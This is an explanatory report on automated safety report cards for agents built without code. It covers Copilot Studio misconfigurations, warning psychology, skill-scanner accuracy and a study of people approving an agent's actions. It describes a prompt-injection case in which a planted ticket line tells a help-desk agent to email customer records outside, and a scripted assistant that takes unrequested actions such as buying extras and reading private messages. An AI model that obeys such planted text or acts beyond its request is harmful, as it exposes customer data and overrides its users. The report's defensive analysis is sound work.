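# Safety report cards for people who build AI agents without code: what warning research says about getting them heeded

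## What no-code builders make and what warnings they see

A safety report card for an AI agent shows a grade, a list of the agent's problems and a recommended fix for each one. An agent is an AI system that can act through connected tools as well as answer questions. It can read files, send email or change records. Building one used to take programming skill. Now people with no professional software training build agents by picking settings from menus, connecting a few accounts and writing instructions in plain language. They are called no-code builders, or builders for short. Dangerous settings look much like harmless ones, and a builder has no particular reason to know the difference. The report card is meant to find the dangerous settings automatically and explain them to the person who chose them. That person may or may not then change anything, and researchers who study warnings have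 worked on versions of that question for decades.

### Assembling an agent

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a builder writes instructions describing the agent's job, selects documents it may use, and adds connectors. A connector lets an agent use an outside service or data source, such as a mailbox or a customer database. Before publishing the agent, the builder also chooses whether users have to sign in, whose account the connectors run on, and who gets access to the agent.

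OpenAI's Agent Builder, released in October 2025, replaces the forms with a canvas. Builders arrange and connect nodes on it, according to the *Agent Builder* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products. One kind of node pauses for a person's approval, and another screens for unwanted inputs and outputs. Both are optional, so the agent's safety depends partly on how the builder puts it together. The index found no safety evaluations for Agent Builder, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that 25 of the 30 products it covers disclose no internal safety results.

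### The help-desk agent

In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten misconfigurations that it keeps finding in real organizations' agents. In its opening example, someone on a support team builds a help-desk agent with simple instructions, then connects it to a company database so that it can use customer information from internal tables to give better answers. They turn off sign-in because they think the agent is only shared internally and the data belongs to employees anyway.

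Under Copilot Studio's default settings, a colleague who opens the agent signs in with a Microsoft account, and the connectors run on that colleague's credentials. A colleague who isn't allowed to see the customer table therefore can't see it through the agent.

When a builder turns off sign-in, anyone who has the link can use the agent. "Shared internally" then describes only where the builder posted the link, because an outsider can also use the agent if someone forwards the link to them.

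The lack of sign-in probably also changes what the agent will fetch. The database connection has no user account to run on, and the obvious substitute is the builder's. Microsoft warns that when an agent runs on its builder's credentials, every user inherits the builder's permissions. A stranger with the link could then query the customer database with a support employee's access rights. By Microsoft's count, this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems on the list.

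Prompt injection takes a little more effort than the ways of getting at the data described so far, which need no technical skill, but it reaches further. An attacker plants text in something the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. If the builder lets the help-desk agent read incoming tickets and email updates to customers, an attacker can file a ticket that complains about a late delivery and ends with a line telling the agent to email its customer records to an outside address. Microsoft describes this risk for any agent in which the AI chooses a message's recipient and content when sending it. The attacker doesn't need the link to the agent, and turning sign-in back on would not stop the attack.

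### What Copilot Studio's scan covers

Copilot Studio already scans an agent's settings automatically, and Microsoft's documentation lists three changes to the defaults that produce a warning.

| Setting | Default | Change that triggers a warning | What the change allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Users sign in with a Microsoft account | No authentication | Anyone with the link can use the agent |
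| Credentials for connectors | Each user's own | The builder's own | Every user acts with the builder's permissions |
| Sharing | Shared with no one | Shared with everyone in the organization | Staff in unrelated roles, or an intruder with a minimal account, can reach the agent |

The builder, whom Microsoft calls a "maker", sees these warnings while designing the agent and again when publishing it. Microsoft describes the publishing check as a chance to deal with security concerns before going ahead. A check at publishing is a publish gate, which can either warn or block. Microsoft's check warns, though administrators can separately set policies that forbid agents without sign-in.

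If the help-desk agent came from Copilot Studio, its builder twice saw a warning about sign-in and released the agent anyway. Perhaps nobody else saw anything, since Microsoft says security teams rarely get an active signal when someone creates such an agent.

The scan is also narrow. Microsoft lists it as a remedy for only three of the ten misconfigurations it identifies, the three in the table. The scan does not warn about the database connection, an email action that can send to outside addresses, or a password pasted into the agent's configuration. Microsoft assigns those to other controls, many of them managed by administrators, such as data policies, agent inventories and protection that runs while the agent is working. That division of labour is defensible, but a builder who restores sign-in and sees the warning disappear knows only that three settings are at their defaults.

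After publication, the builder sees a different display. Microsoft's *Agent runtime protection status* page describes a column that labels each agent "Protected", "Needs review" or "Unknown", with a green shield for "Protected". Clicking the label opens a breakdown into authentication, policies and content moderation. A problem in authentication or policies changes the overall label to "Needs review", but content moderation doesn't affect it. The builder can go straight from the detailed view to the relevant settings. According to Microsoft's release plan, these views are meant to build "a sense of security and trust", which is slightly worrying because they are also supposed to alert people to problems.

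### How builders check their own work

Builders who checked their agents carefully would have less need of a safety report card. The best recent comparison comes from people who make software with AI, which is closely related to building agents. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 "vibe coders", who describe a program in plain language, let an AI write it and judge the result mostly by running it. The respondents, recruited through the online panel Prolific, were 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals.

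The three groups agreed that AI-written code is often flawed, and the survey found no significant difference between them on any question about its quality. They differed in how they dealt with the flaws. On a five-point scale, the median non-developer gave a 4 to the statement that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code, compared with a 3 for novices and a 2 for professionals. Non-developers were also more inclined than professionals to respond to an error with another prompt instead of looking for the cause. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never do.

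These are self-reports, and the questions about quality covered flaws in general, not security holes. Group membership may also matter less than it seems to. When Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had used the tools and how many hours they spent coding with and without AI, group membership no longer predicted how people checked. More hours of coding without AI weakly predicted more frequent checking. So the deficit looks like a lack of practice, and a builder who has only used menus and prompts may not be getting the relevant practice.

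When the survey asked what would make AI-written code safer to use or trust, one participant asked for clear explanations, "automatic error or bug warnings, and easy suggestions for improvements or fixes", which is close to what a report card would provide. But safety, privacy and risk control was the least common of the four themes in the answers, and people mainly wanted the code to work.

The AI tool doesn't reliably make up for its user's lack of security knowledge. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that coding agents produced insecure code even when they explicitly recognized the risks, and that many left security review to the user.

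There is less evidence about agents themselves. For *AgentBuilder*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people and then watched 14 others build agents with a no-code research tool (unrelated to OpenAI's product). Each of the 14 had half an hour to design an agent that orders from a coffee chain's website. The agents ran on the live site, logged in to a real account with payment details attached. Twelve of the 14 had never used an agent. The participants were not a random sample, since all of them worked at one large technology company and several were software or machine-learning engineers.

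Participants missed much of what their agents did. One had switched off the preview of the agent's actions and did not notice the agent put four croissants in the cart. Seven could not accurately recall what their agent had done. Another participant watched the agent enter the account password without asking and called it "definitely not the most comfortable thing". The debugging view was meant to help, but one person mistook a technical description of the web page for the agent's reasoning and so gave a wrong account of its earlier actions. In another session, the agent's written reasoning mentioned a large latte when it had ordered a medium.

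Liang and colleagues studied user experience, not security, and they present their results as hypotheses for later work. But the study casts doubt on whether builders can find security problems by watching an agent run. Its participants were technically literate and were paying close attention to a coffee order. A builder whose customer table is open to strangers would see no sign of the problem, because the agent still answers the builder's test questions well.

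### What a report card adds, and what a warning has to get through

A report card starts with a scan of an agent's settings, and possibly its instructions and connectors. Each problem the scan reports is a finding. The card shows a grade, the findings and a recommended fix for each. For the help-desk agent, it might show a D, a finding that anyone with the link can query the customer database, and a button that opens the sign-in setting. A clean grade means a top grade, a "pass" or a report with no findings.

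The communication-human information processing model, developed by Wogalter, is a standard account in psychology of what happens between a message like that and a change in behaviour. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) used it to organize research on workplace warnings, and *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) describes its stages. A source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, whose attention has to switch to the warning and stay there. The next stages are comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and finally behaviour. A block at any stage can end the process.

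Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), adapted the model to computer security. She added interference, because an attacker or a technical fault can keep a security message from arriving. She also added capabilities, because security systems often ask people to do things they can't do. In short, a warning works only if people receive it, notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it.

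The sign-in warning could fail at any of these points. It might never appear, or appear among so many other notices that the builder clicks past it. Cranor cites user studies in which some people had never noticed the lock icon in their own browser. The builder might read "No authentication" without understanding that it lets in outsiders. Or they might understand this but decide that it doesn't matter for an internal tool, which is roughly what happens in Microsoft's story. They might also lack motivation to act, since they want to release a help-desk agent and the warning holds that up. Even a fully persuaded builder still has to find the right setting, change it and be able to tell that the change worked. Cranor treats not being able to tell whether a fix worked as a common cause of failure, and the natural remedy on a report card is to scan again and update the grade.

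Losses at each stage add up quickly. If four in five builders got through each of the five stages, only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would fix the problem. These numbers are invented, and real stages overlap. Cranor describes her framework as a checklist for finding weak points, not a precise model of how people process information, so it can suggest where a card will fail but not how often.

Cranor defines a warning as a message that alerts people to take immediate action against a hazard, and a status indicator as one that reports which of a few states a system is in. She also ranks messages from active, which interrupt people, to passive, which people can easily ignore. Copilot Studio's publish-time message is a fairly active warning, and its green shield is a passive status indicator. A report card's findings work as warnings, and its grade works as a status indicator.

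That mixture matters because people can respond to a card in two ways. Heeding means changing or stopping an action because of a warning, as when the help-desk builder turns sign-in back on. Reliance on silence means treating the absence of a warning as evidence of safety, as when the same builder sees no further findings and stops worrying about the database connection. Getting warnings heeded does not make silence more trustworthy, and it may well lead people to rely on silence more, if those who have learned to take the findings seriously take their absence just as seriously.

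In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026), students reviewed skills, which are add-ons that give an agent a new ability. When they found nothing wrong in a skill's code, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe, without asking what installing it would authorize the agent to do. The instructors noticed this in class but didn't measure how often it happened, and their follow-up survey had only 11 respondents. These students already knew how to review code. A builder who can't has even less to go on besides the verdict, and that verdict may be uninformative. For example, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *Report Builder* (2026) page marks a skill "Pass" and "SAFE" after an analysis of zero files.

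### The missing trial

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of a letter-graded report card with people who build agents without code. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether these builders heed a grade, or whether a clean one makes them careless.

Several grading schemes already exist. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes one-page report cards with grades from A to F, but they grade AI models, so the model behind the help-desk agent would get the same grade whether sign-in was on or off. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* covers agents and produces a risk report from the builder's own answers, but builders need to know what prompt injection is to answer whether they have tested for it. *SkillTester* (2026) converts a security score for skills into "Pass", "Caution" or "Risky". *AgentStripes* (2026) grades agents' code repositories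 and tests whether the scores stay stable when a different panel does the judging. Stable scores are useful, but they don't show what builders do after seeing them.

Studies of how people respond to AI warnings mostly involve users of AI products. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a field study in which a browser extension records a week of someone's chatbot use before showing any warnings, so that the researchers can compare behaviour before and after. The largest relevant experiment is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), with 2,610 participants. Some saw a label disclosing that an AI system was sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear. The labels lowered trust in the system slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. Agent builders may behave differently,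 since they can change the thing the warning is about. But a trial with them would have to count changed settings, because a card could easily make builders more wary of an agent without getting them to restrict it, even if anyone with the link can use it.

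## How often the scan is right

A scan can raise a false alarm, where it reports a problem that isn't there, or make a miss, where it fails to report a real one. Tests of scanners usually measure the share of faulty agents that the scanner catches and the share of sound agents that it wrongly flags. A builder can't work out from these rates alone how likely a warning or a clean grade is to be right, because that also depends on how common faulty agents are.

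### What the error rates mean for a builder

Call the share of agents with a fault *p*, the share of those that the scan catches *d*, and the share of sound agents that it wrongly flags *f*. Then:

Share of warnings that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Share of clean results that hide a fault = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

The first fraction is the share of agents with a warning that deserve it, and the second is the share of agents with a clean result that don't deserve it.

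Suppose an organization has 1,000 agents and a scan that catches 90% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 5% of the agents are faulty, the scan flags 45 of the 50 faulty agents and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings are correct.

| | 5% of agents faulty | 30% of agents faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents flagged | 45 | 270 |
| Sound agents flagged | 95 | 70 |
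| Warnings that are true | 45 of 140 (32%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
| Clean results that hide a fault | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 30 of 660 (4.5%) |

Both columns describe the same scanner. A builder who ignores a warning will usually be right if faults are rare, but ignoring warnings is dangerous when faults are common. A clean result is also about eight times as likely to be wrong when faults are common.

The example treats the scan as a single test, but a report card combines many checks, and their false alarms add up. If ten independent checks each wrongly flagged 10% of sound agents, about 65% of sound agents (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would get at least one false finding. The figure would be lower in practice because real checks overlap, but each check a vendor adds still makes a report with no findings less likely.

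### Scanners that disagree

The best measurements of scanner accuracy come from marketplaces for agent add-ons called skills, which are mostly text files of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. Skill scanners look mainly for malicious authors, whereas a no-code builder's faults are mostly careless settings. The job is otherwise similar, since both involve checking whether instructions and permissions are dangerous.

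ClawHub, the public marketplace for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, runs several scanners on each skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal checks a skill's files with about 70 antivirus engines. A static analyser searches the text and code for fixed patterns, such as exposed passwords. SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, adds a language model to assess what the instructions would have an agent do.

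SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.8% and the static analyser 6.6%. Just over half of the skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both, which is only slightly more overlap than chance would produce.

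Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners inspect different things. ClawHub's final review, in which a language model weighs the scan results along with other evidence, classified 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of these and SkillSpector only 6.8%, presumably because the evidence was in attached code. Of the 25,504 skills the review classified as suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. Fifty of the 206 malicious skills had not been flagged by any scanner.

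Koc and colleagues, several of whom work for NVIDIA or the foundation behind OpenClaw, conclude that the disagreement does not reflect flaws in the scanners. Their data can't establish that, because the final verdicts are also automated and, as they acknowledge, the study measures agreement, not correctness.

It isn't always clear what counts as a false alarm. One skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files through the user's logged-in session. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, against an average of 59 for suspicious skills, but the final review classed it as clean. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the access is powerful and the skill is open about it. Likewise, permission to email outsiders is normal for a sales agent but alarming for a help-desk agent that can read the customer table. A scan that checks only the permission can't always distinguish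 the two, so it will give both builders the same warning even though only the help-desk agent has a real problem.

### How reliable is "do not install"?

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring accuracy in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. They first collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills. Of these skills, 45.8% had a "do not install" recommendation, and 91.4% had at least one finding of low severity or above.

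Most of those "do not install" verdicts can't have been about malicious skills. Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Research that found 341 among 2,857 ClawHub skills (12%), while Yang and colleagues cite a study that confirmed only 157 among 98,380 public skills (0.16%). Even at the higher rate, malicious skills would account for only about a quarter of the verdicts. Some of the other flagged skills may have had real weaknesses, since another study that Yang and colleagues cite found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills.

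Yang and colleagues then tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. They ran each scanner that used a language model with three models, so the results below include ranges.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | 7% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, fixed rules only | 52% | 17% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 69–94% | 7–22% |
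| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 80–88% | 7–14% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) with a language model | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| skill-vetter (community-made) | 92–95% | 6–31% |

Skill-vetter had the best overall result, catching 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagging 6.3% of benign ones. Those rates are better than the ones in the 1,000-agent example. But by the first formula, only about 2% of skill-vetter's warnings would be true if 0.16% of skills were malicious, and two-thirds would be true if 12% were.

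These rates may not carry over to no-code agents. Some of the benign skills were unusually hard cases that earlier researchers had mislabelled as malicious, which probably inflated the false-alarm rate. More importantly, Yang and colleagues left out skills that were harmful but not ill-intentioned, because the scanners don't treat them as a separate category. The help-desk agent belongs in that category, since its builder meant well but turned off sign-in.

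The causes of the errors probably generalize better than the error rates. Of the findings behind false alarms, 36% concerned access to credentials or local files, usually for ordinary purposes. For example, a scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls for users because the skill logs in by sending its access key to the service that issued it. Other false alarms came from words like "system" or "policy" that happened to match a rule.

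Scanners that used a language model had detected the malicious behaviour in 64% to 90% of the attacks they missed, depending on the scanner, but rated it too mild to block or dismissed it on review. In 19 cases, skill-vetter let a skill through on condition that the user first dealt with the dangerous part. A report card that shows a good grade above an unfixed finding would repeat that mistake. In another 39 cases, skill-scanner's language model never received the skill's instructions because they exceeded a size limit. The clean result meant only that the instructions had not been checked, as with the "Pass" that Gen Agent Trust Hub gave after analysing zero files.

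Scanners that use a language model also gave different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran each of these scanners three times on the same skills. On one set of skills from real marketplaces, SkillSpector's verdict changed between runs for 57.4% of skills and AI-Infra-Guard's for 64.3%. The most consistent scanner, skill-scanner, changed its verdict for 16.3%. Overall accuracy mostly stayed stable, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a consistent score even though individual verdicts changed. Scanning again is the obvious way to confirm a repair, but a better grade on the second scan may be due to chance.

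Better instructions to the language model can greatly reduce errors, but not on every dataset. Yang and colleagues added two instructions to skill-vetter, aimed at the causes of error they had identified. In one test, its false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 per 150 benign skills, and its misses fell too. On a dataset not used in the earlier analysis, the original skill-vetter missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, although it had previously caught 93% with the same model. With the new instructions, it missed 114.

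The choice of language model mattered just as much in *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), where detection ranged from 35% to 95% across four models. *SkillVetBench* also reports a test in which its language-model stage made no mistakes on 78 malicious and 22 benign skills. But 22 benign skills are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 10% of benign skills would make no errors on 22 of them about one time in ten.

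### Working out what a connector can do

A scan of a no-code agent also has to identify what the agent's connectors allow it to do. Each connector offers one or more tools, which are single operations such as sending an email or deleting a file. A tool's technical name often doesn't make its consequences clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether a language model could sort tools by consequence from their names, descriptions and input formats. The model labelled what each tool could do, such as read, send, delete or spend money.

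Three people had independently labelled the same tools. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, the model's full set of labels matched the human set 69.0% of the time, and its main label matched 90.0% of the time. Across all 120 tools, keyword search matched the full set of human labels 43.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the model.

To measure the effect of the labeling errors, Yan simulated rules that each forbade one kind of action. Using the model's labels, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to a person reduced missed blocks only from 14% to 11%, and it raised the share of harmless tools that triggered an unnecessary prompt from 4% to 7%. Referral helped so little because the model's confidence was seldom low, even when its label was wrong, and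 only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

Yan also ran the classifier ten times on each of 20 tools. The labels for the ten clear-cut tools never changed, but five of the ten difficult ones got different action labels on different runs. Yan had chosen many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a typical set of connectors might give better results. But every description was honest, and a malicious developer's might not be. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to act as a security boundary by itself, and used hand-checked labels instead in the accompanying user study.

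### Faults the scan doesn't look for

These rates are for problems that a scanner tries to find, but Copilot Studio's scan warns about only three of the ten common faults on Microsoft's list. The other seven include unencrypted web requests, agents with no instructions and connections nobody uses any more.

Poor coverage makes a clean result far less reliable than ordinary inaccuracy does. If each of the 300 faulty agents in the earlier example of 1,000 has one of ten equally common faults, a scan that looks for only three of those faults, and detects each one 90% of the time, finds 27% of all faults. It misses 219 faulty agents instead of 30. About a quarter of the agents it passes (219 of 849) are faulty, compared with 4.5% in the earlier example. Microsoft doesn't say how common each fault is, so the real proportion could be much higher or lower.

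The gap is only partly technical. Microsoft publishes at least one ready-made query for each of the ten faults, and a security team can run them to find affected agents, but the builder doesn't see the results. A report card could close some of the gap by showing the builder those results.

A scan could still miss problems by checking a setting too shallowly. The 2025 scan from Lovable, a tool for building apps from prompts, checked whether database access rules existed but not whether they worked. A scan that reads only files and settings, like Hossain and colleagues', also can't observe what happens when the agent runs, so it can't detect a prompt injection that arrives in a support ticket after the scan.

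### Why a result goes out of date

Two of Microsoft's ten faults usually appear after publication. A connection goes dormant when people stop using it, and an agent becomes orphaned when its owner leaves the organization or loses their account. Neither event changes the agent's own configuration. People can still call a forgotten published agent, and it may still have its old access.

The builder can add a connector or rewrite the instructions after the scan. The outside service and the language model that runs the agent can change too. Koc and colleagues mention "rug pull" attacks, in which a developer alters a tool after people have come to trust it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENT-RISK* that records of an agent's past behaviour stop being representative if someone changes a tool, or the model behind a fixed name, without declaring it. The builder may see no sign of either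 change.

Skill marketplaces give some sense of how quickly skills change. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identified 13,564 skills for software engineering but discarded 2,067 (15%) because their code repositories no longer existed. Of the skills examined, 2,042 were last updated in January 2026, and the number last updated in each month generally rose through May. Counting each skill only in the month of its latest update favours recent months, but the figures still suggest that a scan from the previous autumn would often describe an older version.

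Hossain and colleagues repeat a scan whenever the skill's version or the judging model changes, and store the judging model's name with each result. A report card could do the same for the agent's settings, connectors and underlying model. It would also need to show the scan date, because otherwise a builder can't tell whether an A describes the current agent or last year's.

### What false alarms and misses do to trust

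Psychologists have studied how people adapt to unreliable alarms, mostly by giving students simulated monitoring tasks. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students partly adjusted to how valid a warning was but kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts: compliance, which is close to heeding, and reliance, which corresponds to relying on the system's silence.

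According to Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), a rational user's response to a warning should depend only on how often warnings are true, and their response to silence only on how often silence is right. In terms of the two formulas above, false alarms should make people ignore warnings without making them distrust clean results.

People don't behave that way. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had a spoken alert that caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials with no failure. Its warnings were true 56% of the time, better than the 32% in the example with 5% of agents faulty. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a failure, compared with 0.41 seconds for a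 group with a perfect alert and 0.91 seconds for a group with no alert. They also tracked the target worse while the alert was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge even though the alert never missed a failure.

Another group had an alert that missed 32 of 40 failures but gave no false alarms. They also watched the gauge, but when the alert sounded they responded as fast as the group with the perfect alert. So misses only made people rely less on the alert's silence, while false alarms also made them respond less readily when it sounded.

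Each of those faulty alerts made only one kind of error, which is unrealistic. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), used systems that made both. Sixty students searched blurred images for a target digit after seeing a red "threat" or green "no threat" cue. In two of the groups, 90% of the green cues were correct. Students gave weight to those green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct, but the green cues had no measurable influence when only 75% of the red cues were. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did not significantly change how students responded to the red ones. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

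The rate of false alarms doesn't always matter this much. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings about road hazards whether or not the system was fairly reliable. Earlier driving studies have conflicting results on whether compliance falls as false alarms increase.

If builders react as the students did, a report card full of false alarms will make them discount its clean grades as well as its warnings. That would protect them from over-reassurance, but only by making the card useless. A card that warns less often may over-reassure them instead. The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' and Dixon and colleagues' studies learned after every trial whether their answer was right, but builders get no such feedback. They will recognize some false alarms because they know what their agent is for, but a missed flaw can stay hidden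 until someone exploits it.

Misses are hard to spot even when the evidence is on the screen. In the experiments in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people who searched images with help from a simulated AI model consistently found it harder to notice what the model had missed than what it had wrongly marked. In many cases they overlooked more of its errors when it was accurate overall. Participants who screened images for cancer in *The message matters* missed more cancers when the software displayed "No Recall" than when it displayed "Recall". A disclaimer on the card may not help much, because warning people in the image-search experiments to look out for particular kinds of model error had very little effect.

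## When to interrupt, ask or block

Suppose the scan correctly finds that anyone with the link to the help-desk agent can query the customer table. The building tool could show a passive indicator, such as a red badge on the agent's page, or a warning that the builder must dismiss before continuing. It could make the agent ask a person before each query, or let the builder set a standing rule in advance, such as never reading customer records for someone who hasn't signed in. Or it could prevent the builder from publishing the agent, which is a hard block. A block doesn't rely on somebody paying attention at the right moment, as the weaker options do, but it does rely on the scan being right.

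### Badges and interruptions

Browser makers faced this choice about twenty years ago, when they started warning people about phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews the early experiments. In 2006, Wu, Miller and Garfinkel gave 30 people browser toolbars with passive warnings and tested them with phishing attacks. Twenty of them fell for at least one attack. In a follow-up, ten people saw warnings that interrupted them. None gave away a PayPal password, but four fell for an attack on a shopping wish list.

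In 2008, Egelman, Cranor and Hong compared passive and interrupting warnings more directly. They sent fake shopping emails to 60 people who thought they were in a study about shopping. Phishing worked on 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning, and nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.

Passive indicators fail partly because people don't look at them. When Whalen and Inkpen tracked the eyes of 16 people browsing normally, none looked at the lock icon. Copilot Studio's green shield also relies on people looking at it without being prompted.

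Akhawe and Felt then studied warnings outside the laboratory, recording people's responses to more than 25 million of them in Chrome and Firefox in spring and early summer 2013. Each warning filled the page but let people continue. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismissed to reach the site.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site spreads malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
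| Site is phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of these warnings, but they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's identity warnings. That figure includes both reckless and sensible decisions. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas a badly configured but harmless site can set off an identity warning. An earlier study had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites set one off.

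Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Someone who left one suspicious site and visited another nine times would therefore have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked people outright from some important sites, such as PayPal, when it couldn't verify them, so the warnings people could dismiss appeared on sites where they probably had less to lose. Akhawe and Felt estimate that the blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers' click-through rates.

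Extra clicks don't seem to have deterred people much. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks to dismiss, but 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet people dismissed Chrome's more often. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and then click whatever is necessary. They didn't design the study to test this, but their results are a reason to doubt that a second "Are you sure?" would improve a publish gate.

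Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings either. In Firefox, Linux users dismissed 18.2% of malware warnings and 34.8% of phishing warnings, while Windows users dismissed 7.1% and 8.9%. But Windows users dismissed more of Chrome's malware warnings than Linux users did, and an operating system is a crude measure of skill. Still, builders without a software background may be more willing than professionals to heed a warning they understand.

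### Why laboratory results look worse

In laboratory studies by Sunshine and colleagues and by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, between 55% and 80% of participants dismissed Firefox's identity warning. In the field, the rate was 33% for a slightly newer version. Mozilla had changed the wording, but the laboratory setting probably explains some of the difference. In the Sotirakopoulos study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

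People were also more cautious when they had something to lose. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 57 people saw an identity warning while logging in to a bank. Overall, 53% continued past the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

Field data have gaps too. Akhawe and Felt could observe only people who had agreed to share usage data, and they couldn't tell whether a particular identity warning was correct. The Firefox identity figure comes from a pre-release version with fewer than 11,000 recorded warnings.

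Both kinds of study may overestimate how often builders will heed warnings. Someone who heeds a phishing warning closes a tab and loses very little, but a builder who heeds a warning at publishing has to change something they made and thought was finished.

### Asking about each action

The closest experiment on agents involved people who supervised one, not people who built one. Yan, whose classifier for tools appeared in the previous section, ran it in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. They followed a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. Nobody had requested the other seven:

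- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- deleting an old timesheet permanently
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages

One group of 34 participants allowed or denied each action. For a second group of 44, a language model let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested actions. The third group of 35 set rules before the day began. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Yan fixed the model's decisions and the action categories in advance, so classifier errors couldn't affect the comparison.

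| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than when people had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than with the model-assisted design (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference, equivalent to about 1.4 more unrequested actions going ahead per person, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The required actions mostly went ahead in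 every group, and the rules didn't reliably save time.

The main reason is that participants mostly used the rules to put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Even for private information, 23 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". In this scenario, "never" would have stopped two unrequested actions with no downside, though participants could not have known that when they wrote the rules.

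The "ask" rules sent 199 unrequested actions back to participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically. Some participants also went against what they had said before the simulated day about what an assistant should do. They were asked about 56 unrequested actions that matched an earlier "never", and they approved 24.

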